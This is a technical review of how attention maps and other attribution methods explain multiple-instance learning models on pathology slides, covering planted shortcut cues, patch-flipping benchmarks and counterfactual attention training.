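They describe the trend as consistent, but on slide 051 the largest effects are almost the same. When a tumour is large and the model's confidence is very high, removing any one patch may lower that confidence only slightly, so a small maximum effect isn't a reliable sign of a shortcut. Removing whole tumours gives much stronger evidence.

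### Text, blur and pen lines on cancer slides

Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, planted their cues on the slides with metastases instead. The three kinds of mark were a blur, a red line resembling a pen stroke, and the words "Clever Hans", the name of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In one design, the researchers marked every metastatic slide and varied the share of marked patches. In the other, they varied the share of metastatic slides that carried the mark, and marked about half the patches on each marked slide.

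To confirm that the models used the marks, the researchers measured AUC on test slides altered in the same way. With a few minor exceptions, AUC rose as the marks became more common. It generally rose less when only some slides carried the mark, so a small cue on every metastatic slide seems to mislead a model more easily than a large cue on only a few.

They then ran each model on every metastatic test slide with and without the mark, and kept only the slides whose predicted class changed. This filter is sensible because the mark certainly affected the output on those slides. But it also excludes most slides on which the model recognised the tumour anyway, where the mark would have competed with real evidence for attention.

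They used two measures on the remaining slides. The first, Confounder Robustness, is the share of slides where marked patches are more common among the 20% of patches with the most attention than on the slide as a whole. The second is the correlation between the attention weights before and after marking. If the model came to depend entirely on the mark and attention followed the mark perfectly, the first measure would be 1 and the second 0.

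As the marks became more common, Confounder Robustness rose and the correlation fell, so attention moved towards the marked patches. Albuquerque and colleagues concluded that attention maps generally highlight the relevant regions, but that the type and number of marks affect how well they do so. When few slides carried a mark, Confounder Robustness rose much more for text than for blur or pen lines. Blur produced an especially low correlation, and the researchers suspected that the encoder extracts little from blurred patches, which makes their attention weights erratic. If so, some of the change in the map would be noise rather than a sign that the model had found the cue.

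Confounder Robustness is also an easy test to pass. Suppose half of a bag's 1,024 patches carry the mark. The top fifth contains about 205 patches, and the slide passes if 103 of them are marked, even though a viewer would see no preference for marked tissue in the map. Random attention would pass on about half the slides, so scores need to be well above 0.5 to be informative. But if every patch carries the mark, no map can pass, because marked patches can't be more common in the top fifth than elsewhere.

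Albuquerque and colleagues also tried removing a natural cue. Nuclei vary more in size in breast cancer than in a normal lymph node, so they deleted patches with large nuclei from the metastatic slides until the variation no longer separated the two classes. AUC fell clearly more than when they deleted the same number of random patches. But patches with large nuclei are likely to be tumour, so AUC may have fallen because the deletion also removed other cues the model used. The experiment also didn't test the heatmaps, because both measures need the same patches before and after the change.

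### A cue that no patch contains

The two results are compatible because the marks support different labels. Text on a metastatic slide is evidence for cancer, and the researchers examine the map of that same slide. A blue square is evidence against cancer, so the cue on a positive slide is the absence of a square. No patch can show that absence, just as no instance in Raff and Holt's positive training bags could show the missing poison.

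A hypothetical model shows how the tumour can be bright on the heatmap without affecting the prediction. Suppose the head gives every tissue patch, tumour or not, a score of 4 and every blue patch a score of −8. On a positive slide, the logit is 4 however the model distributes its attention, and removing the tumour does not change it. Training on such a slide therefore does not favour any particular distribution of attention. The tumour may be bright because its vectors differ from those of other tissue, or because the model began to learn about tumours before it found the easier cue. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did not test either explanation.

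On a tumour-free slide, the same model does need attention. With 10,000 tissue patches and 36 blue ones, the logit falls below zero only if the blue patches get more than a third of the total weight. Each blue patch then needs about 139 times the weight of an average tissue patch, so a rescaled map would be dark almost everywhere except at the square. Unless the head gives the blue patches an enormous negative score, an attention map of a tumour-free slide should expose the shortcut. The published map is of a slide with a tumour, so the experiment doesn't show that attention misses a cue that is present.

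*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in ordinary image classifiers. It defines a unit in a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs a negative connection to whatever detects the concept, and positive input from something else to activate it when the concept is missing. In the made-up model, ordinary tissue provides that positive input.

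When a concept is missing from an image, standard attribution methods can highlight only the source of positive input. Hesse and colleagues therefore propose also explaining a class's output on images from other classes. In a toy task, images in one class contained a green pixel and images in the other did not. The usual map for the class without the green pixel highlighted pixels of other colours. When they explained that class's output on an image with a green pixel, the green pixel received a negative attribution.

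Hesse and colleagues also ran an experiment on photographs of skin lesions that closely resembled the one with blue squares. In a real collection, benign lesions often appear beside colourful patches. They exaggerated this by putting a patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. On test images without patches, the model correctly classified 99 per cent of malignant lesions but only 4 per cent of benign ones, because it labelled almost every image without a patch malignant.

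A common remedy is to penalise the model during training when its benign output depends on the patch. This raised average accuracy on images without patches from 0.51 to 0.77. But when Hesse and colleagues put patches on malignant lesions, the corrected model recognised only 17 per cent of them, so it was still treating the patch as evidence against malignancy. Penalising the malignant output's dependence on the patch as well raised this to 43 per cent, and accuracy without patches to 0.81, the same as for a model trained on unbiased images. The patch still had an effect, since the model recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without one, although Hesse and colleagues say this method successfully removes the bias. In a model built on learned concepts, developers can make a blunter correction by setting artefact concepts to zero and retraining, as *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning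 for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) did.

### What a removal search can find

Removing the tumour from a positive slide can show that the model doesn't need it, but not that the missing square is the reason. The removed area also has to be large, because slides contain so much redundant evidence. Li and Su report that removing the patches an attention model selects barely changes its prediction in slides with no planted shortcut.

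The cue should be easier to find on slides that the model classifies as negative. In the made-up model, only the blue patches lower the logit. A search for patches whose removal raises the logit would delete the blue patches one by one, and the prediction would turn positive before they were all gone. A researcher who suspects pen marks can test this more directly by copying one into a positive slide. HIPPO can run both tests, but Kaczmarzyk and colleagues reported neither and inferred the model's rule from the tumour removal.

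### Cues in every patch

Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the resulting colour differences can extend over all the tissue, unlike a blue square, which has a specific location. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut of this kind without altering any images. They took slides from two hospitals and chose training sets in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees, from not at all to perfectly. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated. They did this for four classification tasks with six patch encoders, using attention MIL and a Transformer aggregator.

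Balanced accuracy fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis became stronger, but the size of the drop varied widely. Averaged over all link strengths and all four tasks, attention MIL scored 85.0 per cent with the CONCH encoder and 67.3 per cent with KAIKO. A low average can mean that the hospital link misled the encoder or that the encoder was weak to begin with. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences lowered the average score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and task.

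Carretero and colleagues did not test heatmaps, but an attention map could hardly reveal this shortcut. A model could put all its attention weight on the tumour patches and use their colour to identify the hospital the slide came from. The map would correctly show where the information came from, but not that the model had ignored the disease. A map of signed contributions has the same limitation.

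Real shortcuts can also be genuine tissue features. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found that models predicting molecular markers from slides often became less accurate when the usual correlations between markers were absent, according to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* A model that predicts one marker from the visible signs of another may well attend to tumour tissue throughout.

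Explanations that name concepts avoid the ambiguity about which feature of a patch the model uses, but they can still name the wrong concept. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) tested this in a simulation with one true concept among many spurious ones that also predicted the label. Whether the explanation recovered the true concept depended strongly on how many spurious concepts there were and how accurately the true one was measured.

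The simulation's settings suggest why this is hard. A typical spurious concept separated individual patches of the two classes with an AUC of only 0.7. But each slide had 20 patches, and averaging 20 independent scores of that quality separates the slides with an AUC of about 0.99. Training on slide labels then does little to favor the true concept over the spurious one.

### When the heatmap falls on the tumour

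Researchers have long checked attention models by comparing their maps with tumours. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) introduced CLAM, a widely used attention model, and showed its maps of kidney and lung cancers beside a pathologist's rough outlines. The paper described the highly attended features of one lung cancer as strong evidence for the model's diagnosis.

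The blue-square model would have passed the same check. A map that highlights the tumour is reassuring only to the extent that a model using a shortcut would be unlikely to produce it, and such a model can easily highlight the tumour if its cue is missing from the slide or present in every patch. A map that is brightest on a pen mark is more useful, because it gives developers good reason to investigate. Albuquerque and colleagues' results suggest that attention will often move towards a mark that supports the predicted class. Developers should therefore look at maps of correctly classified slides from every class, including the healthy slides, which a check against tumour outlines leaves out.

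Some shortcuts won't appear on any of those maps, so developers also need tests that change the data. If a pathologist can outline the tumour, developers can remove it and see whether the prediction changes. They can also add a suspected mark to slides of the other class, or test the model on slides where hospital and diagnosis are unrelated. The last two tests require someone to suspect the shortcut first.

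## A test of six explanation methods on ten slide datasets

Besides attention weights, several other methods can score the patches on a slide without changing the trained model. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared them across many pathology tasks in 2026. They drew six kinds of heatmap for the same models, deleted patches in the order each heatmap ranked them, and recorded how the output changed. Three methods did far better than attention, which in many settings was about as good as a random order. How much this result shows depends on how fair the deletion test is.

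### Sixty settings

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues combined each of the benchmark's ten datasets with two patch encoders (UNI2 and Virchow2) and three aggregators (attention MIL, a Transformer and a Mamba model), for a total of 60 settings. They trained the models on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide and tested them on all patches in each slide. The table gives the range of average test performance across encoders and aggregators.

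| Task | What the model predicts | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Metastases in lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | AUC 0.97–1.00 |
| Classification | Lung cancer subtype | AUC 0.86–0.98 |
| Classification | Human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer | AUC 0.88–0.92 |
| Classification | TP53 mutation in lung cancer | AUC 0.62–0.71 |
| Regression | Activity of the gene AURKA in breast cancer | Rank correlation 0.65–0.69 |
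| Regression | Score for a DNA-repair defect (HRD) in breast cancer | Rank correlation 0.60–0.63 |
| Survival | Breast cancer | Concordance 0.58–0.65 |
| Survival | Brain tumours | Concordance 0.74–0.76 |
| Survival | Kidney cancer | Concordance 0.68–0.71 |
| Survival | Colorectal cancer | Concordance 0.58–0.64 |

In regression, evidence "for" a number makes sense only relative to a reference value. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore trained the HRD model to predict the distance from 42, the clinical cutoff, so that positive evidence pushes the prediction above 42. The survival models estimate the probability $S_k$ that a patient survives beyond each of four time intervals. The risk score is $-\sum_k S_k$, which ranges from −4, for a patient certain to survive all four intervals, to 0. The researchers note that it is conceptually unclear how an attention map relates to this score.

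### How each method scores a patch

For attention MIL and Mamba models, the attention map shows the weights from the pooling step. A Transformer has attention weights in every layer, and a procedure called attention rollout combines them. Rollout averages the weight matrices within each layer, averages the result with an identity matrix so that each patch keeps half of its own information, and multiplies the matrices from all layers together. The map shows how much of each patch reaches the vector the model uses for its prediction.

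The squared-gradient method measures how sharply the output responds to small changes in a patch's features. Squaring removes the sign, so the map can't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output. Gradient × input keeps the sign by multiplying each gradient by the feature's value and adding up the products. For attention MIL with a linear head and no bias, this gives

$$\mathbf{h}_k\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_k}L = a_k s_k + a_k\,(s_k - L)\,(\mathbf{h}_k\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_k} e_k),$$

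where $e_k$ is the patch's raw attention score. The first term is the patch's contribution to the logit. The second describes how attention would shift if the patch's features grew slightly, which may have little to do with why the model produced this output.

Gradients describe only small changes around the actual input, and a model that is already certain may hardly respond to any of them. Integrated gradients therefore fades in the whole bag $\mathbf{H}$ from zero and averages the gradients along the way:

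$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_d h_{kd}\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{kd}}\right|_{\alpha\mathbf{H}} d\alpha .$$

The patch scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real bag and its output for a bag of zeros. The bags partway between the two don't correspond to any tissue, though, and the model may respond to them unexpectedly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the relevance $r_j$ of every value among the values that fed into it, in proportion to the amount $q_{ij}$ that each one supplied:

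$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, r_j .$$

The total score stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the patch scores add up to the output, apart from a small term that keeps the division stable. Conservation doesn't guarantee that a map is correct, since giving every patch an equal share would also preserve the total.

To adapt the method to MIL, Hense and colleagues took a rule from earlier work on Transformers that treats the attention weights as constants on the way back. Feature $d$ of patch $k$ receives

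$$R(h_{kd}) = \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\,R(z_d),$$

where $R(z_d)$ is the relevance of the same feature in the slide vector. With a linear head and no bias, the scores for patch $k$ add up to exactly $a_k s_k$, its contribution to the logit. In a Transformer, the rule traces relevance back through every layer, so evidence that the model moved from one position to another returns to the patch it came from. Mamba layers need further approximations of the same kind, which treat enough of the layer's factors as constants to make it behave like a linear one.

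Single, the method from Early and colleagues, runs the model once per patch, and each run is very short because the bag holds only that patch. Leaving out one patch at a time takes as many runs, but on almost full bags. Hense and colleagues considered Single the only practical method of this type for whole slides.

### Patch flipping

The benchmark's test comes from pixel flipping, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes for ordinary images. Researchers remove the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and watch how fast the output falls. In patch flipping, they sort a slide's patches by heatmap score, split them into 100 groups and delete one group after another, running the model each time. If $X_m^{\pi}$ is the bag after $m$ deletions in the order $\pi$, the area under the output curve is

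$$\mathrm{AUPC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m^{\pi}).$$

They do this twice, once deleting the highest-scoring patches first (descending order) and once deleting the lowest-scoring first (ascending order). With a faithful map, the output should fall quickly in the first case and stay high in the second. The final score, called symmetric relevance gain, is the area between the two curves:

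$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUPC}(\text{ascending}) - \mathrm{AUPC}(\text{descending}).$$

A random order scores zero on average, and a map that ranks the patches backwards gets a negative score.

The example here is the three-patch slide from the discussion of Additive MIL, with one patch deleted per step. Relevance propagation and Single rank the tumour first, the connective tissue second and the normal gland last. Attention ranks the connective tissue above the tumour. The table shows the logit after each deletion.

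| Patches deleted | Single or relevance propagation, highest first | Same, lowest first | Attention, highest first | Same, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.63 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −5.00 | 2.00 | −5.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by 3 | −1.823 | 0.964 | −1.530 | 0.331 |

The gain is 2.79 for both Single and relevance propagation, and 1.86 for attention. Attention scores lower because it ranks the connective tissue above the tumour, but its gain stays well above zero because it ranks the gland last. The full bag and the empty bag appear in both curves and cancel out, so the array of zeros that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues had to feed the model in place of an empty bag does not affect the score.

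The reason for deleting in both directions comes from work on photographs. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared ways of filling the holes left by deleted pieces of an image. When they filled the holes with content from training images, integrated gradients was the best of three methods if the most influential pieces were deleted first and the worst if the least influential were deleted first. When they filled the holes with a diffusion model, those two results were reversed. Combining both directions gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing image content.

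### Three methods ahead of the rest

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked the six methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7 on every test slide. The average rank over all settings was 1.8 for Single, 2.1 for relevance propagation and 2.8 for integrated gradients. Gradient × input, attention and squared gradients averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. The top three averages add up to 6.7, and the lowest possible sum is 6, so the top three methods ranked above the other three and the random order in about 94 per cent of pairwise comparisons on the same slide.

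A statistical comparison of the scores on each slide produced the same two groups, with attention and the random order both in the weaker one. Which method performed best depended most on the type of aggregator. Relevance propagation was consistently best for Transformers, while Single was best for attention MIL and Mamba models, particularly in regression and survival. The patch encoder made little difference.

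Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe two settings in detail. In the first, attention MIL predicts the HRD score. Single had an average rank of 1.5 and relevance propagation 2.1, though the difference in their scores was negligible. Both maps highlighted the same part of the tumour as evidence for a score above 42, but only the relevance propagation map separated a small area of opposing evidence from a large irrelevant one. In the second setting, a Transformer predicts survival in kidney cancer. Relevance propagation had an average rank of 1.4, against 2.3 for both Single and integrated gradients, and the attention map marked considerably different tissue from the relevance propagation map.

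The researchers recommend relevance propagation for Transformers and Single for the other two aggregators. When those methods are too hard to implement, they suggest integrated gradients, since standard software already includes it. They also advise developers to repeat the comparison, which requires no labels, on their own models.

Attention was most competitive in classification. On Camelyon16 with attention MIL, its scores did not differ significantly from those of integrated gradients. Hense and colleagues found something similar in 2024, deleting patches only from the highest-ranked down, on slides the model had classified correctly. For the same model and dataset, the area under the output curve (lower is better) was 0.65 for attention, 0.62 for integrated gradients, 0.61 for Single and 0.51 for relevance propagation, compared with 0.94 for a random order. On lung cancer subtypes, attention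 did much worse than relevance propagation, with 0.70 compared with 0.25.

However, the 2024 test and the benchmark gave different results for integrated gradients. With a Transformer, integrated gradients did no better than a random order on three of the four datasets in 2024, but it was in the leading group in 2026. The later study used different encoders, more tasks and both directions of deletion, any of which may explain the difference. Such reversals are common with images. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that different evaluation strategies give conflicting rankings, and *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes of settings can alter the outcome enough for someone to rig a comparison. The benchmark's 60 settings protect it against a lucky choice of model or dataset, but they all use the same test, so the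 ranking may depend on that test.

### Near random because of the missing sign

Attention's results may be near random partly because opposite effects cancelled out, as they did in Early and colleagues' removal test. If deleting the most attended patches lowers the predicted HRD score by 20 on one slide and raises it by 20 on another, those patches influenced the prediction on both slides, but attention's average gain is near zero.

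This may be why attention did better in classification than in regression and survival. When a model detects a metastasis, the patches it attends to most will usually support that diagnosis. In a survival model, those patches may indicate either a good or a bad outcome, and on many of the high-risk slides that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested, deleting the most-attended patches raised the predicted risk. Squared gradients, like attention, have no sign, and they were also in the weaker group.

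A version of the test that measured only the size of the change, not its direction, would show whether attention at least identifies the tissue that matters.

### Whether the reduced bags are natural inputs

A well-known weakness of pixel flipping is that the model's output may fall because an image with holes is unlike anything in the training data, not because the image has lost evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that both effects contribute to the fall. A MIL model needs nothing to fill the holes, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that deleting patches therefore does not create an out-of-distribution input.

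There is good evidence that deleting patches is a reliable way to remove content, at least for moderate deletions. Blücher and colleagues measure the reliability of a removal method by deleting random pieces and checking how much confidence the model keeps in its original class. The random-order deletions in the 2024 test are effectively the same measurement. Across four datasets and two aggregators, the area under the output curve was between 0.84 and 1.00, so deleting patches at random did little harm to the predictions, as expected for models trained on random samples of each slide.

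Patch flipping, though, doesn't delete patches at random. The bag may contain only the most tumour-like patches near the end of the ascending order, and only fat near the end of the descending order, unlike any random sample of a slide. The bags also become very small. Slides in the 2024 study had about 10,450 patches on average. On a slide of that size, the last fifth of the deletions leaves bags smaller than the 2,048 patches used in training, and the last deletion before the bag is empty leaves about 100.

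How much this matters depends on the aggregator. Attention MIL with a linear head treats a small bag like a large one, because its logit is always a weighted average of the patch scores. A bag of pure fat therefore gets the same score that the model gives to fat on a full slide, though that score may be medically meaningless. A Transformer doesn't guarantee this consistency, and its output can change greatly as the bag shrinks. The HPV model, for example, gave a whole slide a low output but every patch alone a high one.

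The symmetric score removes part of this problem. If small bags push the output up by 0.3 whatever they contain, both curves rise by the same amount and the area between them doesn't change. But this rise doesn't cancel if it depends on which patches are left. That may well happen in a Transformer, because it mixes information between patches.

Mamba models pose a separate problem because they read the patches as a sequence, so each deletion changes the distances between the patches that remain. In a simplified layer whose memory halves with every patch, a sixteenth of a tumour patch's signal reaches a patch of immune cells if three patches of fat lie between them. Without the fat, half of the signal does. Deleting the fat therefore makes the interaction between the other two patches eight times stronger, and the test counts this change as an effect of the fat. Training on random samples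 prepares the model for gaps in the sequence, but it does not prevent these changes in distance.

Deleting patches changes the sequence a Mamba model reads, so a map could correctly describe how the model used the original sequence and still score badly. The same applies to aggregators that encode where each patch lies on the slide. The claim that deletion is harmless is sound for attention MIL, but nobody has established it for small bags in a Transformer or for models that depend on order.

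### Two identical tumour patches

Even in attention MIL, deleting one patch at a time can understate the importance of redundant evidence. Suppose a slide has two identical tumour patches, each with a weight of 0.45 and a score of 4, and one normal patch with a weight of 0.10 and a score of −2. The logit is 3.4, which is a cancer probability of 0.97. Deleting one tumour patch lowers the probability only to 0.95, because most of the weight shifts to the other. Deleting both lowers it to 0.12. Single deletions therefore give each tumour patch a value of 0.02, although the two together account for a drop of 0.85. Early and colleagues gave the same warning about leaving out single instances.

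Patch flipping works better because deletions accumulate. When a map ranks both tumour patches above the normal one, the probability collapses at the second step, and the gain is 0.30. But a map that ranks one tumour patch first, the normal patch second and the other tumour patch last has a gain of exactly zero, because the tumour patches are identical and the order is the same forwards and backwards. This map does no better than chance, even though it correctly ranks a tumour patch first and that patch is enough for a confident diagnosis by itself.

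On a real slide, a tumour may fill 30 per cent of the tissue. Even with a perfect map, the test then has to delete most of 30 groups before the output falls, which limits the score any method can reach. This makes raw scores from different slides hard to compare. Ranks are safer because they compare methods on the same slide.

### What a high score leaves untested

For attention MIL with a linear head, the test also favours Single. The logit of every reduced bag is a weighted average of the single-patch scores, so sorting patches by those scores tends to give a nearly optimal order. Patches that the model ignores hardly affect the result, wherever a map ranks them. Suppose a patch would score 10 alone but has an attention weight of 0.00001. It adds 0.0001 to the logit, and relevance propagation would show it as almost neutral. The Single map may show it as the hottest patch on the slide,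 but this barely worsens its patch-flipping result.

Single shows how the model would judge each piece of tissue alone, including tissue that barely affected the prediction. Someone who wants to know what produced a prediction therefore has reason to prefer relevance propagation, even where Single ranks slightly higher.

Patch flipping also uses only the order of the patches, whereas the colours on a heatmap suggest amounts. A map could rank every patch correctly and still make a trivial region look nearly as important as a decisive one. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest that future work check whether the size of a score matches the patch's actual influence, measured in the units of the output. They acknowledge that all six methods give one number per patch and can't show interactions between patches.

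The comparison doesn't include additive models. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues preferred methods that work with any model design. Hense and colleagues had left additive models out of their 2024 deletion test because they considered additive explanations faithful by design and the test therefore inapplicable. The contributions in an additive model do add up to its score, but they don't always predict what deleting a patch will do, as the connective tissue in the three-patch example shows. Running patch flipping on additive models would have shown how much this matters on real slides.

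### Checking heatmaps against gene activity

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also checked their heatmaps without deleting anything. They used breast cancer slides from four patients, one slide each, on which other researchers had measured gene activity at many points across the tissue. They divided the slides into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches and added up each gene's activity in each region. They then trained a Transformer to predict these totals from the patches, without giving it the measurements at individual points. They trained it on three slides and drew heatmaps for the remaining one, doing this for each slide in turn.

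The predictions correlated with the true totals at 0.80 for the gene FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. For FASN, the maps from relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Single correlated with the measured activity at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the fourth, integrated gradients and Single correlated moderately, but relevance propagation failed. The correlations for ERBB2 were more mixed, at 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, 0.29 to 0.35 on another and about 0.15 on the last. Attention maps consistently correlated less well for both genes.

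The other maps came from the same models, so those models must have learned roughly where each gene was active, but the attention maps did not show it. However, the task suits patch scores unusually well because the label is a sum over patches, so each patch has a correct value. There is no such value for a mutation or a survival time. The researchers also chose the two genes partly because they could train a good model for them, and a region of 100 patches is a far easier bag than a slide of 10,000.

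### How one model recognises HPV

In a second application, the researchers used relevance propagation to study how a Transformer recognises HPV infection in head and neck cancer. On each slide they took the 10 per cent of patches with the highest scores for infection, and software identified the cells in them and whether they lay inside the tumour. They then grouped the dataset's 42 HPV-positive slides by the cells in these patches, which produced four groups and one outlier.

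In one group, inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up 44 per cent of the cells in the highlighted tissue. Inflammation of this kind is a known sign of HPV, and a pathologist confirmed it on the slides. In another group, 74 per cent of the cells were tumour cells and few were inflammatory. On five slides in that group, the pathologist found no typical signs of HPV and some features that usually indicate its absence. The model may have picked up a pattern that pathologists don't know. A further group had no strong pattern in the cell types examined.

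The remaining group is the most useful for checking the model. Its highlighted patches contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and all its slides came from the tonsil. HPV-related cancers often arise there, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection.

The groups are hypotheses about the model's strategies, and there are reasons to doubt them. A slide that consists mostly of tumour cells will have mostly tumour cells in almost any tenth of its patches, so the percentages mean little without the cell mix of the whole slide. The researchers also did not delete or add the highlighted tissue to see whether the predictions changed. Running the model on HPV-negative tonsil tumours would directly test the hypothesis about the tonsil group. If it often classified them as positive, that would show it was relying on the tumour's site.

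## Training attention to match its effect on the prediction

Standard training adjusts attention weights only to get the slide label right, so a patch's weight need not match its influence on the prediction. To address this while keeping the attention map, some researchers add terms to the training objective that depend on how the weights affect the model's output.

### Learned weights against random ones

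The idea comes from image recognition. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) measured the effect of an attention map $A$ by swapping in substitute maps $\bar A$, leaving the image features $X$ unchanged, and comparing the predictions:

$$Y_{\text{effect}} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar A}\big[\,Y(A, X) - Y(\bar A, X)\,\big].$$

The measured effect then served as an extra training signal. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to tissue slides in *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*. Their method, CIA-MIL, compares the learned weights with random ones. They tested it on four datasets with two patch encoders. Its accuracy was comparable to that of other MIL models, and removing the most attended patches lowered the model's confidence more than in ordinary attention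 MIL.

A large effect shows that the model's prediction depends on its attention weights, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test does, but it doesn't show that each weight is right. If the head is linear and the random weights average out to equal ones, the effect is the logit minus the plain average of the patch scores. In the three-patch example, that is 0.16 − (−0.97) = 1.13, a clear gain for cancer, even though the connective tissue has most of the weight and contributes almost nothing.

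The same four researchers later wrote *CAR-MIL*, which describes CIA-MIL as a separate method and uses it as a baseline. They object that CIA-MIL's random weights give no control over how the attention changes, so CAR-MIL learns the alternative weights.

### A second attention map

CAR-MIL adds a second attention network to an ordinary attention model. Both networks read the same patch vectors and feed the same head, so their outputs can differ only because their weights do. If $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{e}'$ are the raw attention scores from the two networks, and $\mathbf{L}$ and $\mathbf{L}'$ the resulting class logits, training minimises

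$$J = \mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{L}, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{L}-\mathbf{L}', y) + \lambda\, D(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}').$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the logit of the true class $y$ is well above the others. The first term trains the main network to classify the slide. The second is small when switching to the alternative weights lowers the true class's logit more than any other class's. The third keeps the two sets of raw scores close, so that a small shift of attention changes the prediction. The distance $D$ is either the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores or one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

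*CAR-MIL* calls the second map counterfactual, but the second term doesn't require a different prediction. If the main network gives cancer a logit of 10, the alternative gives it 5, and both give no cancer a logit of 0, the second term is already down to 0.007, although the alternative network still predicts cancer with a probability of 0.993.

Both distances also allow larger changes than "close" suggests. Cosine distance ignores scale, so an alternative network whose raw scores were all a hundredth the size would count as identical, even though its attention weights would be nearly equal to one another. With the absolute difference, the two maps had an average correlation of −0.67 on the BRACS breast slides, so each was close to a reversal of the other. This can happen when raw scores vary little. For example, swapping scores of 0.1 and −0.1 changes the absolute difference only slightly,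 but it reverses the ranking and, after rescaling, the colours.

The supplement to *CAR-MIL* derives what the alternative network should learn if the head is linear. The effect of a small change in a patch's raw score on the logit of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial e_k} = a_k\,(s_k^c - L_c).$$

This is the removal effect from the three-patch example with its sign reversed and without the division by $1-a_k$. On a real slide most weights are tiny, so the two quantities are almost equal in size. The alternative network should therefore move attention from patches whose removal would weaken the prediction of the true class to patches whose removal would strengthen it. In the three-patch example, the values are −0.04 for the connective tissue, 0.55 for the tumour and −0.52 for the gland, so the tumour would lose attention first.

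The derivation supports fewer conclusions about the main map, which is the one a pathologist would normally see. With two classes and a given head, the second term pushes the main network's raw scores in exactly the same direction as ordinary training. The ordinary push fades as the model becomes confident, but the second term's push fades only as the two networks' outputs move apart. CAR-MIL may sharpen the main map, but it doesn't change what the map's weights mean.

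### What the digit bags test

The researchers tested CAR-MIL on two of the three digit tasks that Hense and colleagues designed, training each model ten times. The table compares CAR-MIL with ordinary attention MIL, for which they scored instances by attention and, separately, by Single. "Supporting" is the AUPRC for finding supporting instances, and "both" is the average of that and the AUPRC for finding opposing instances.

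| Task | Model and scores | Bag AUC | Supporting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent Pairs | Attention MIL, attention | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.615 |
| Adjacent Pairs | Attention MIL, Single | 0.857 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Adjacent Pairs | CAR-MIL, two maps | 0.941 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| 4-Bags | Attention MIL, attention | 0.991 | 0.868 | 0.531 |
| 4-Bags | Attention MIL, Single | 0.991 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
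| 4-Bags | CAR-MIL, two maps | 0.996 | 0.868 | 0.897 |

On Adjacent Pairs, the main map became clearly better at finding supporting digits. The model also became more accurate, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning the rule more fully. On 4-Bags, where the original model was already accurate, the main map didn't improve.

The large gains in the last column are due in large part to the scoring. To find opposing instances, the researchers inverted the ordinary attention map, while for CAR-MIL they used the second map. But under the rules of these two tasks, no instance opposes the true class of its own bag. In Adjacent Pairs, the digits that oppose class 0 are the same ones that support class 1. Inverting the attention map ranks these digits last, whereas the original map would have scored about 0.77 on both lists. CAR-MIL's 0.846 is a modest gain over that.

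The tasks therefore can't show whether the second map serves its stated purpose of finding evidence against the model's own prediction. *CAR-MIL* omits Hense and colleagues' third task, Pos-Neg, which could have shown this because its bags mix digits that favour the true class with digits that count against it.

### Accuracy and removal curves on slides

The researchers used the UNI encoder on five datasets of real slides. The table gives AUC, with two exceptions. The BRACS results are balanced accuracy over seven classes, and the last row gives the AUPRC of the attention map against the tumour outlines.

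| Task | Attention MIL | CIA-MIL | CAR-MIL, absolute distance | CAR-MIL, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| BRACS | 0.382 | 0.376 | 0.408 | 0.431 |
| Camelyon16 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
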